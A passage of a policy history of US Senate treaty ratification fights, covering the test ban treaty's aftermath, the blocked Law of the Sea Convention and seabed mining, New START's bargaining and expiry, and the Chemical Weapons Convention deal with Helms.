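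Kimball blames Republican hostility to Clinton, who had survived an impeachment trial that February, but also faults Clinton for never appointing anyone to run a campaign for the treaty. Lott insisted that the vote "was not about politics". Party loyalty best explains the vote to return to the treaty, when 24 Republicans who had asked to avoid a final vote helped bring one on. It explains the final result less well, because many of those Republicans had real doubts about the treaty. Public opinion made little difference. In a June 1999 poll publicised by the treaty's supporters, 82 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve it.

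### What survived the vote

Helms had wanted the Senate to reject the treaty outright so that the next president would be free of it. But Daschle had told senators earlier that day that only a president could end a signatory's obligations. The day after the vote, Clinton also said the signature "still binds us" unless a president removed it. No president has removed it. The treaty stayed before the Senate and went back to the Foreign Relations Committee when that Congress ended.

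The moratorium on testing also continued. Even Republicans who had voted against the treaty wanted to keep the moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), from a US government news service. They objected to a permanent legal ban, which a later president could not end as easily as a policy.

The United States also kept paying for the monitoring network. Kimball feared that Helms and his allies would cut the contribution, which was $20 million in 1999 and $16 million in 2000. For 2016, the administration requested $33 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). The network therefore operates even though the treaty is not in force, and the United States gets much of the benefit of the monitoring without ratifying the treaty.

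Later presidents did not try for another vote. George W. Bush never asked the Senate to reconsider. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but turned to New START instead. In 2016 his administration proposed a United Nations resolution on the test ban. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the plan, published as *The Administration's Proposal for a U.N. Resolution* (2017). Donald Trump's first administration declined to seek ratification, but said it would not resume testing unless the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required it. President Joe Biden supported the treaty but did not press for a vote.

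### Testing policy since 2023

Russia had ratified the treaty, but revoked its ratification in 2023. Like the United States, it is now a signatory that has not ratified.

In October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people took him to mean tests of missiles and other delivery systems. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon denied any plan to resume nuclear explosions. Experts interviewed by Defense News (Losey, 2025, *Experts*) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

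Eleven months later the United States had not carried out a nuclear test, and Trump had not repeated the statement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But on 24 September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called the instruction a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT.

The administration was also looking for ways to reduce the risk of an arms race with China. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was pressing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. The visits would not need the Senate's consent if the two governments arranged them through a political commitment.

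## The Law of the Sea Convention, never brought to a vote

A treaty can fail in the Senate without a vote. If 34 senators say publicly that they will oppose it, its supporters have little reason to bring it to the floor. This happened to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in 2012, eighteen years after President Clinton submitted it. By then the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations had all supported it, as had the military and much of industry.

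### What the Convention governs

More than 150 countries negotiated the Convention from 1973 to 1982. It sets rules for shipping, fishing, drilling, research and pollution, and divides the sea into zones. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007), a report recommending approval, describes the zones in detail.

| Zone | Distance from the coast | What the coastal country controls |
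| --- | --- | --- |
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | Everything, but foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" |
| Contiguous zone | 12 to 24 nautical miles | Enforcement of customs, tax, immigration and health laws |
| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 nautical miles | Fish, oil, minerals and other resources |
| Continental shelf | 200 nautical miles, or farther where the shelf extends beyond that | Resources on and under the seabed |
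| Deep seabed | Beyond all national zones | Nothing; an international body regulates mining |

The Convention also protects passage through straits and the freedom to sail and fly beyond the territorial sea. American forces rely on these rights every day. The treaty gives the United States the largest exclusive economic zone in the world.

### Reagan's refusal and the 1994 agreement

The United States objected to the rules for mining the deep seabed, which has nodules rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 text put this mining under a new International Seabed Authority. It limited production, required the transfer of mining technology, and did not guarantee the United States a say in the Authority's decisions. Reagan (1982), in *Statement on United States Actions Concerning the Conference*, recalled that he had offered to support ratification if negotiators corrected the mining rules.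 They had not done so to his satisfaction, and he refused to sign. Reagan (1983) repeated the refusal but announced that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation and overflight.

Britain and other allies shared these objections, and the administration of George H. W. Bush prepared the way for new negotiations. The resulting 1994 agreement removed the compulsory technology transfers and the production limits. It would also give the United States a permanent seat on the Authority's Council if it joined. Any decision that placed a substantive obligation on the United States, or that had budgetary implications, would need American consent. The United States signed this agreement in July 1994. It never signed the Convention itself, so it would have to join by "accession", which needs the same two-thirds vote.

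Supporters said the 1994 agreement had fixed what Reagan disliked. Republican senators Jim DeMint of South Carolina and David Vitter of Louisiana disputed this in a dissent to the committee's 2007 report. They quoted Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, which records a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* (Groves, 2007) made the same case for the Heritage Foundation.

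Soon after the refusal, Reagan's chief negotiator, James Malone, attributed it to the seabed mining provisions. But in 1995, according to the dissent, he said that the treaty's "collectivist and redistributionist provisions" had been at the core of the refusal and were still in place. The 1994 agreement therefore met the objections that the Reagan administration had stated publicly at the time, but perhaps not all of Reagan's own.

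### Two favourable committee votes

Clinton sent the Convention and the 1994 agreement to the Senate on 7 October 1994. The committee's account lists no hearings on them until October 2003, by which time the Bush administration had named the Convention as one of five "urgent" treaties. The committee approved the Convention 19 to 0 in February 2004, but the full Senate did not take it up, and it went back to the committee when that Congress ended.

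Bush again asked the Senate to approve the Convention in May 2007, and on 31 October the committee backed it by 17 votes to 4. Biden, Obama and John Kerry of Massachusetts were among those in favour, and the committee's Republicans voted six to four for it. The next day The Washington Times (2007) reported that Republican leaders were seeking 34 signatures on a letter of opposition, hoping to persuade Bush and the Democrats to put off a floor vote, which never took place.

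The committee had received letters supporting the convention from 31 companies and organisations, including the Chamber of Commerce, the American Petroleum Institute, AT&T and the World Wildlife Fund. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and every living former head of the Navy also supported it. Five organisations wrote to oppose it.

### Thirty-four senators

In 2012 Kerry, who by then chaired the committee, held a new round of hearings. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Defense Secretary Leon Panetta testified together at the first. But most of the committee's Republicans were now strongly opposed, according to *Senate Panel Takes Up Law of Sea Treaty* (Weiss 2012), and Kerry said in May he did not intend to hold a vote before the November elections.

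The opponents used the time to collect commitments. DeMint organised a letter to Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, which 31 Republicans signed (Arms Control Association, *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*). On 16 July three more Republicans, Johnny Isakson of Georgia, Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, declared their opposition, bringing the total to 34, enough to block the Convention. The list of opponents in TheBlaze's *No Backdoor Kyoto Protocol This Year* (2012) includes Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader.

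Kerry suggested he might try again after the election (Lobe 2012, *U.S.: Republicans Sink Law of the Sea Ratification for Now*), but the Senate never voted on the convention.

In 1999 Republicans controlled the Senate floor, so Kyl kept his count of test ban opponents quiet until Lott could call a vote. In 2012 Democrats controlled the floor, and publishing the count of the convention's opponents was a way to stop them from calling one. A public letter also makes it harder for senators to change their minds, because they would have to break a written promise.

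Even with endorsements from admirals and companies, the Convention needed the votes of some fairly conservative senators. Democrats held 53 seats, including two independents, so they had to win over at least 14 of the 47 Republicans. The conservative senators had little to gain from voting yes. The United States already enjoyed most of the rights the Convention would confirm, and no deadline or crisis made ratification urgent in the way Russia's invasion of Ukraine did for the NATO protocols in 2022. Opposing the Convention also pleased conservative activists in an election year. Heritage Action (2012) led the lobbying against it, and Portman and Ayotte were both possible running mates for Mitt Romney, according to the Associated Press's *Sea Treaty all but dead, 34 GOP senators oppose*.

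The Senate's usual ways of winning over doubters were also weak, because the Convention forbids reservations except where it expressly allows them. Senators could attach understandings, and the committee's 2007 resolution included many, but these could not change what the Convention required.

### The opponents' case

Much of the opposition was about money. A country that drills on its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must eventually pay up to 7 percent of the value or volume of production through the Seabed Authority, which distributes the money to other members. Mining companies would also pay fees. DeMint and Vitter thought it unwise to create an international organisation with the power to tax. The oil industry nevertheless wanted the United States to join. Paul Kelly, testifying for the industry in 2007, said membership could bring international recognition of American rights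 over more than 291,000 square miles of extended shelf. Kelly's argument suggests the payments were worth making, but a senator could still object to international taxation in principle.

Opponents also feared lawsuits. The Convention requires members to accept binding settlement of many disputes, and in some kinds of dispute the UN secretary-general would choose the arbitrators if the parties could not agree on them. DeMint and Vitter cited a case that Ireland had brought against Britain over a nuclear plant on land, and warned that the Convention's pollution rules could become a "backdoor Kyoto", a way to impose climate limits the Senate had not approved. The committee replied that members need only "take into account" international standards on pollution from land, and that binding settlement would not cover such pollution from the United States. The committee's reading may well be right,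 but an international tribunal could disagree.

The same problem arose for military activities. The Convention lets a country exclude them from binding dispute settlement, and the committee's resolution did so. The resolution also stated that each country alone decides which of its activities are military. The two dissenters pointed out that the Convention does not say this, so a tribunal would probably decide for itself. Their objection was sound, because an American understanding could not stop a tribunal from doing so.

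DeMint and Vitter objected on sovereignty grounds that the United States would pay 22 percent of the Authority's costs but have only one vote in an assembly of more than 150 countries. Supporters answered that the Council makes the important decisions, and that the United States could block the most significant ones there. It would also have a seat on the finance committee as long as members' contributions funded the Authority. The supporters had the stronger argument, at least for decisions that would create new American obligations.

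Heritage Action argued that the United States had "little to gain" from joining, but Bush argued that membership would give the country a "seat at the table" when others interpreted or changed the rules. This benefit is real but hard to measure.

### Following the rules without joining

Since 1983 the United States has treated most of the Convention as customary law. The committee found in 2007 that joining would require almost no change to American law, identifying only a future statute to enforce decisions of the Convention's seabed court. Refusing to ratify has therefore made little difference to American conduct on navigation.

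Staying out of the convention has had more effect on American influence and legal security. The United States cannot vote in the Seabed Authority, obtain a mining contract from it, or take full part in the commission that reviews claims to extended continental shelves. If a member sets its limits on the basis of the commission's recommendations, those limits become final and binding.

Countries have also kept adding to the rules. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee lists a further agreement under the Convention, on protecting marine life in international waters, and dates the last action on it to December 2024.

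Custom also leaves room for disagreement about which rules bind a country that has not joined. In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that even a non-party must assess the effects of seabed mining beforehand and prevent pollution from it, but accepts that a more specific treaty rule on mining pollution does not bind the United States directly.

### Seabed mining since April 2025

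Deep seabed mining is the best test of what the United States can do alone. In 1980 Congress passed a law that lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. Congress meant the law as an interim measure until the country joined an international system. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984 and none since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). NOAA has never issued a permit for commercial mining.

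On 24 April 2025, *Executive Order 14285* (Trump, 2025) told NOAA to speed up licensing under the 1980 law. It also requested a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits of seabed mining was feasible, although benefit-sharing had been one of the main objections to the Convention. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. By 18 November it had found that seven applications, from five companies, were complete enough to review.

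The leading applicant is the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. NOAA certified one of its exploration applications in May, and in August announced an environmental study of the project, which would cover 122,000 square kilometres southeast of Hawaii, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Deep Sea Mining* (2026). Conservation groups sued over the certification in September. They said NOAA had not released the documents the public needed to assess the application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

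An American licence would not guarantee that other countries accept the company's claim. NOAA warned in 2017 that any rights a company has under American law "are not secured internationally". In 2021 the Seabed Authority barred Convention members from mining an area that partly overlaps one of the 1984 licence areas.

The Metals Company also has subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, that hold exploration contracts from the Authority, and its applications to the United States overlap with the areas those contracts cover. After the 2025 order, the Authority's Council requested an inquiry into whether contractors had broken the Authority's rules. The two subsidiaries sued the Authority. In July 2026 the seabed court issued its first orders in a case of this kind but did not decide the dispute, as *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!,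 2026) explains. So the Authority can put pressure on an American project through the project's foreign affiliates, even though it has no power over the United States.

But joining would not have let American companies start mining by now, because the Authority has never approved commercial mining. It has 31 active contracts, all for exploration. Its Council failed to finish the necessary rules in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026), and delayed them again in July, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. As a member, the United States would have had a permanent Council seat during the negotiations over those rules.

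The United States can lease the seabed in its own waters without the Authority's permission. On 19 November 2026 it auctioned its first deep-sea mining leases, off American Samoa, although a federal judge had found that regulators broke wildlife protection law, according to Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026). By the end of the month a federal court had used the Endangered Species Act to halt the administration's Pacific plans, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026).

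The Metals Company said in November that it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on its exploration licence and mining permit for international waters, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The permit would be the first the United States has issued for commercial seabed mining there.

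## New START, approved in 2010 after months of bargaining

The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, nineteen months before 34 Republicans blocked the Law of the Sea Convention. Most Republicans opposed New START. Their lead negotiator, Jon Kyl, was the party's second-ranking senator and had organised the defeat of the test ban treaty in 1999. The Obama administration won 13 Republican votes after promising about $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex (the laboratories and factories that maintain the warheads), giving written assurances on missile defence, and accepting 14 conditions.

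### What the treaty limited

Barack Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, those on long-range missiles and bombers, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit, of 800, included launchers and bombers that were not deployed as well as those that were. The two countries had seven years to make the reductions, and the treaty would last ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017).

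Each side could inspect the other's bases and received regular data on the other's forces. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, the two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and set up a commission that had to meet at least twice a year to settle problems.

Senators had a reason to act soon because American inspectors had not been able to visit Russian bases since an earlier treaty, START I, expired in December 2009. There would be no inspections if the Senate rejected New START, whereas the United States could reject the test ban treaty and still use its monitoring network.

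### Kyl's demands

Democrats and their independent allies held 58 seats when the Senate voted, so they needed nine Republicans if every senator was present. (In mid-November, Marshall (2010), in *Lame Duck Off to Bad START*, put the number at eight, but a Republican then took over a Democratic seat in Illinois.)

In December 2009, before negotiators had finished the treaty, all 40 Republican senators and one independent wrote to Obama demanding that he modernise the warheads and the weapons complex as a condition for ratification, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Obama Bails Out Arms Reduction Treaty by Dramatically Increasing Nuclear Weapons Budgets*. The group was seven larger than the 34 senators needed to block a treaty.

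The military argument for the demand was that, with fewer warheads and no nuclear tests, each remaining warhead had to be reliable. Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did not want to be left with "a collection of wet matches." Robert Gates, the defence secretary, saw no way to keep a credible deterrent with a smaller stockpile unless the country resumed testing or modernised.

Obama had already asked Congress to raise the nuclear weapons complex's budget by nearly 10 percent for 2011. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he included a plan to spend $80 billion on the complex over ten years. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Linton Brooks, who had run the complex under George W. Bush, said "I'd have killed for that budget".

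In August Kyl said the commitment he was seeking could cost up to another $10 billion, though he denied setting a price for his support. He also wanted Congress to appropriate extra money, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010), and that would be hard to do before the end of the year. Woolf's *The New START Treaty* (2011) records that the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 14 votes to 4 on 16 September. Three Republicans voted for it: Richard Lugar of Indiana, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Johnny Isakson of Georgia.

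The Democrats lost seats in the November elections, but the old Senate would sit until January. A congressional aide told the Associated Press that the White House had offered to add $4.1 billion to its plan (The Moscow Times, 2010). Kyl responded on 16 November that the Senate should not vote that year. Peter Baker, quoted in The American Conservative's *Kyl Kills New START*, wrote that the chances of approval "appeared to collapse". The administration still sent its larger plan the next day, bringing the total to about $85 billion. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *Playing Politics on National Security on New START Treaty*, Darling (2010) accused Obama of trying to buy Kyl's vote.

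A delay would probably have killed the treaty. Three of the Republicans who eventually voted for it (Robert Bennett of Utah, Judd Gregg of New Hampshire and George Voinovich of Ohio) left the Senate in January. The 53 Democrats and independents in the new Senate and the ten remaining Republican supporters would have provided 63 votes, four short of the required two-thirds.

### The last week of debate

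Since Kyl would not agree to a vote, the White House made its deal with other Republicans. On 16 December four senior members of the Appropriations Committee wrote to Obama: Democrats Daniel Inouye of Hawaii and Dianne Feinstein of California, and Republicans Alexander and Thad Cochran of Mississippi. They supported the treaty and full funding for the plan, and asked Obama to request the money in every future budget. If he limited non-defence spending, they wanted him to count the weapons complex as defence. Obama agreed on 20 December. Alexander had both letters printed in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010).

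The exchange made the promise more believable than Obama's word alone could have, because a president can only request money, and these four senators would have a large say in whether Congress provided it.

Missile defence was the other main obstacle. The treaty barred each side from converting missile launchers to hold defensive interceptors, but American commanders did not want to do that anyway. Republicans worried more about the preamble, which linked offensive weapons to defensive ones, and about Russia's statement at the signing that a large enough build-up of American missile defences could justify its withdrawal. On 18 December Obama wrote to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, that the treaty did not limit American missile defence programmes and that he planned to deploy all four phases of a new system in Europe. He admitted that he could not take away Russia's right to withdraw.

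John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, proposed deleting the preamble's words about defensive weapons. This would have meant reopening negotiations with Russia, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 59 votes to 37. Senators instead addressed the concern about those words by adding an understanding that the preamble "does not impose a legal obligation".

Michael Enzi, a Republican from Wyoming, complained that supporters kept saying any amendment to the treaty would kill it. He counted only two accepted amendments, both made to the resolution of ratification by unanimous consent. One was on missile defence and the other on the weapons complex. Isakson called these the two contentious points and thanked the committee's leaders for settling them, according to the Congressional Record (2010).

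Kyl drafted an amendment requiring the president to certify that he intended to "accelerate" the design of two new buildings, one for plutonium work and one for uranium, and to request money for them (Congressional Record, 2010). The final resolution has a softer version, in which the president would accelerate the design "to the extent possible". One senator said the package could be called the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010" (Congressional Record).

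The Senate voted 67 to 28 for cloture on 21 December and approved the treaty the next day. The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) lists every vote. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted yes. Three Republicans were absent, which lowered the threshold from 67 votes to 65, so the treaty needed only seven Republican votes. Kyl, McCain and McConnell voted no.

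Enzi explained afterwards that he thought the Senate had rushed its vote and that senators should have seen the full negotiating record. He also objected that the treaty left out tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, in which he said Russia had a ten-to-one advantage. He had also failed to get a guarantee for the land-based missiles, some of which are in Wyoming. More money for the weapons complex would not have met most of these objections.

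### What bound the president

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had recommended 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations, according to its *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The final resolution had 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations. Together with the letters, these provisions gave senators four kinds of assurance.

| Assurance | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
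| Condition | The president must certify every year that the United States can monitor Russian compliance | Binds the president |
| Understanding | The treaty does not restrict future long-range weapons that are not nuclear | Tells Russia how the United States reads the treaty |
| Declaration | Only an Article II treaty may make further significant arms cuts | States the Senate's view, with no legal force |
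| Promise outside the treaty | The president will request about $85 billion for the weapons complex | Depends on the president and Congress |

Most of the conditions required the president to report, certify or consult. For example, if Russia broke the treaty in a way that threatened American security, the president had to consult the Senate, seek an urgent high-level meeting with Russia, and report on whether to stay in the treaty, but did not have to withdraw. Inspectors would visit military bases, so the resolution did not need protections for private companies like those in the resolution for the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 2 February 2011, Obama made the certifications required before ratification (Obama (2011), in *Message to the Senate on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*), and the treaty took effect three days later.

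Another condition required the United States to seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons within a year, though the Senate could not make Russia agree to limits. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried to negotiate limits and failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

The condition on money described the ten-year plan as the minimum the country should spend, but only as "the sense of the Senate", and no condition could oblige a later Congress to provide the money. If Congress provided less, the president had 60 days to report how he would make up the difference and whether the United States should remain in the treaty.

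### Whether the money arrived

The plan would have raised annual spending on the weapons complex from $6.4 billion in 2010 to between $9.4 billion and $9.8 billion in 2020. Ten years at the 2010 level would have cost $64 billion, so roughly $21 billion of the $85 billion was an increase, before adjusting for inflation. Obama had offered most of that increase in May, and later bargaining added only about $5 billion.

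Congress gave the complex less money for 2012 than the plan called for. Obama then requested about $7.6 billion for 2013, instead of the planned $7.9 billion, and postponed the plutonium building by at least five years. Kyl accused the administration of breaking faith with the Republicans who had voted for the treaty, but the Senate could no longer withdraw its consent. Kyl also suggested that Obama might be using the budget deficit as an excuse to shrink the nuclear forces, according to Heritage Action's *New START's "quid pro quo" Stops* (2012).

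Senators got much of what they had bargained for on the weapons complex, but later than promised and partly from Donald Trump, who had not made the promise. Obama had promised to pursue the programme only for as long as he was in office. In 2018, under Trump, Congress appropriated more than $10 billion for the complex, above the $9.2 billion to $9.3 billion in the plan. The United States is now also replacing its long-range missiles, bombers and submarines. On missile defence, Obama dropped the fourth phase of the European system in 2013.

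The early shortfall may have made the next side payment harder to offer. In February 2012 Heritage Action cited the shortfall as a warning to senators who were under pressure to approve the Law of the Sea Convention and the test ban treaty.

### Whether the money won votes

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, offer a theory of how side payments work. They start from the problem that most senators know less than the president about whether a rival will keep its side of a treaty. In their model, a politician's payoff from military spending is

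(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military and *f* is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is the advantage the country gets from being stronger. Hawks care more about this advantage, so they have a higher *g*. A president with a low enough *g* would like to cut spending even if the rival cheated. That president's support for a treaty therefore tells senators little about whether it is safe.

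A hawkish senator with expert knowledge can solve this problem by endorsing the treaty. In return, the president can offer that senator more defence spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues find that the endorsement can persuade other senators even if they know about the deal, provided the endorser is hawkish enough. This is probably because a strong hawk would lose more from a bad treaty than the president could afford to offer in extra spending.

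Their article treats New START as a case in which Obama won ratification by agreeing to modernise. Kyl was the obvious endorser, but he voted no after winning the commitment, so the theory fits Corker and the two Republican appropriators better. On 24 November, Corker and Kyl said in a joint statement that they could not support cuts without adequate attention to modernisation, and Corker then voted yes. Alexander cited the $85 billion as one of his main reasons for supporting the treaty, along with the inspections and the military's support. In 2012 he said he doubted the Senate would have approved it without the promise of money.

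Money was not the first consideration for every Republican supporter. Susan Collins of Maine told the Senate that she had first asked whether the treaty made the country better off, and concluded that mutual, verifiable reductions improved national security (Congressional Record (2010)). Corker and Isakson had already voted for the treaty in committee, two months before the last increase.

Seven of the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty would have had to switch sides to defeat it. The extra $5 billion alone probably did not decide that many votes, and seems mainly to have made a yes vote easier to defend for senators who were already inclined to support the treaty. But without the $80 billion plan, seven of the 13 could easily have voted no, because every Republican in the Senate had demanded modernisation before seeing the treaty.

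Republican foreign policy experts also made it politically safer for their party's senators to vote yes. Kissinger, who had opposed the test ban, signed a joint article for New START with four other Republican former secretaries of state. The commander of the nuclear forces and seven of his predecessors thought 1,550 warheads were enough. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, credits these senior figures with reassuring the Republicans who voted yes. Voters put little pressure on senators either way. In a Pew survey that month, a majority supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it.

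Both sides of the arms debate criticised the bargain. Spencer Abraham, a Republican former energy secretary, argued that modernisation was necessary in any case, so senators should not vote for a treaty in return for it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico objected that a treaty to reduce nuclear weapons was producing larger nuclear weapons budgets. Kreps and colleagues point out that such spending partly offsets the cuts a treaty makes.

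### Extension, suspension and expiry

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021. Its text allowed one extension of up to five years if both presidents agreed. Joe Biden, who had taken office two weeks earlier, and Vladimir Putin extended it for the full five years. Russia's parliament voted on the extension, but the Senate did not, because it had consented to the extension clause in 2010. One of the Senate's declarations asked presidents to submit to it any agreement that materially changed the treaty's obligations, but the treaty already allowed the extension.

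By then the inspections had stopped. The two countries had agreed to suspend them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures.

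Even so, the limits seem to have held fairly well. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the department said in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Although it had no inspections to rely on, the department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above any limit.

The treaty did not allow a second extension (Congressional Research Service, *Extension of New START Central Limits*, 2026). In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he turned the offer down in a social media post and called for a new treaty instead (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer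 of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026). His officials wanted the new treaty to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal. Chinese officials answered that Russia and the United States should make cuts first.

No binding agreement has replaced New START. The Russian government told parliament on 11 February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This is only a political commitment, and American inspectors cannot check it. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* points out that the treaty's expiration also ended the regular reports to Congress on Russian compliance and tactical weapons, which the Senate had required.

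On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement set no limits on weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and gave no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may leave some room for talks. In December there were still no negotiations on a successor to New START (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

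## The Chemical Weapons Convention, approved with 28 conditions

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and opens private chemical plants to international inspectors. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, two and a half years before rejecting the test ban. The Convention is the closest American precedent for international inspection of private industry, including any future inspection of data centres, because New START inspectors visited military bases rather than private companies.

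### What the Convention asks of chemical companies

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses, so a ban that covered only armies would be easy to evade. The Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes weapons such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry uses in bulk.

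Governments must declare their relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors then make two kinds of visit, according to the Congressional Record (1996).

In a **routine inspection**, inspectors check a plant that the government has declared. A facility agreement usually sets the terms for Schedule 2 plants, and owners of Schedule 3 plants can ask for one. The agreement lists the areas, computers, records and samples that inspectors may and may not examine.

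A member country that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to carry out a **challenge inspection** at short notice. Inspectors can go to any site, declared or not, but the military may shield classified equipment unrelated to the Convention.

### Three years without a vote

The George H. W. Bush administration finished negotiating the Convention in 1992 and signed it in January 1993. Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. His arms control director expected it to be in force by 1995, but the White House did little to push for a vote while Democrats still controlled the Senate, according to *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997). Parachini chaired a coalition that campaigned for the Convention. Republicans won control of the Senate in the November 1994 elections, and Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

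The Clinton administration sought a Senate vote in September 1996, during the presidential campaign. The Republican candidate, Bob Dole, opposed the Convention, and Clinton could not find 67 votes. Arms Control Wonk's *How Bob Dole Rescued the Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts that Clinton asked Trent Lott, the majority leader, to postpone the vote, and Lott agreed. Clinton asked for a similar delay on the test ban treaty in 1999 but did not get one.

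A month later the sixty-fifth country ratified the Convention, which meant it would take effect in 180 days, on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. If the Senate had not acted by then, American chemical companies would face trade sanctions, and the United States would have no part in writing the inspection rules, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate Approves Treaty To Ban Chemical War*. The test ban put no such pressure on senators, because it could not take effect without the United States.

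The threat of sanctions helps explain why chemical companies wanted the Convention even though inspectors would visit them. The industry had opposed the 1925 protocol against the use of poison gas, but in 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association ran a major campaign for ratification. This made it harder for Helms to argue that surprise inspections would hurt American business. Seventeen former senior commanders also signed a letter of support.

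### The deal with Helms

The chairmen of the Senate's foreign relations, intelligence and armed services committees all opposed the Convention, and Helms could keep it from the floor. He said he would block it unless the administration reorganised the foreign affairs agencies, according to Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997). On 17 April the Senate ordered his committee to release the Convention the following week. On 18 April the administration announced that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the U.S. Information Agency would merge into the State Department.

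A White House adviser called the timing "only coincidence". Clinton said there was "no linkage" and that he thought the plan was good on its merits (White House's *Remarks by the President in Press Availability* (1997)). Helms's spokesman called the plan "a huge victory" and said his side had "conceded nothing on chemical weapons".

Given Helms's threat and the dates, the denials are hard to believe. Parachini writes that Helms released the Convention after extracting a commitment to the merger. In *ACDA USIA Merger into State* (2016), from ADST's collection of diplomats' oral histories, a former official calls the reorganisation "part of the price" paid to Helms. The administration had been studying a reorganisation since January 1995, so it may well have wanted some version of the plan anyway, but it had a strong reason to announce the plan that week.

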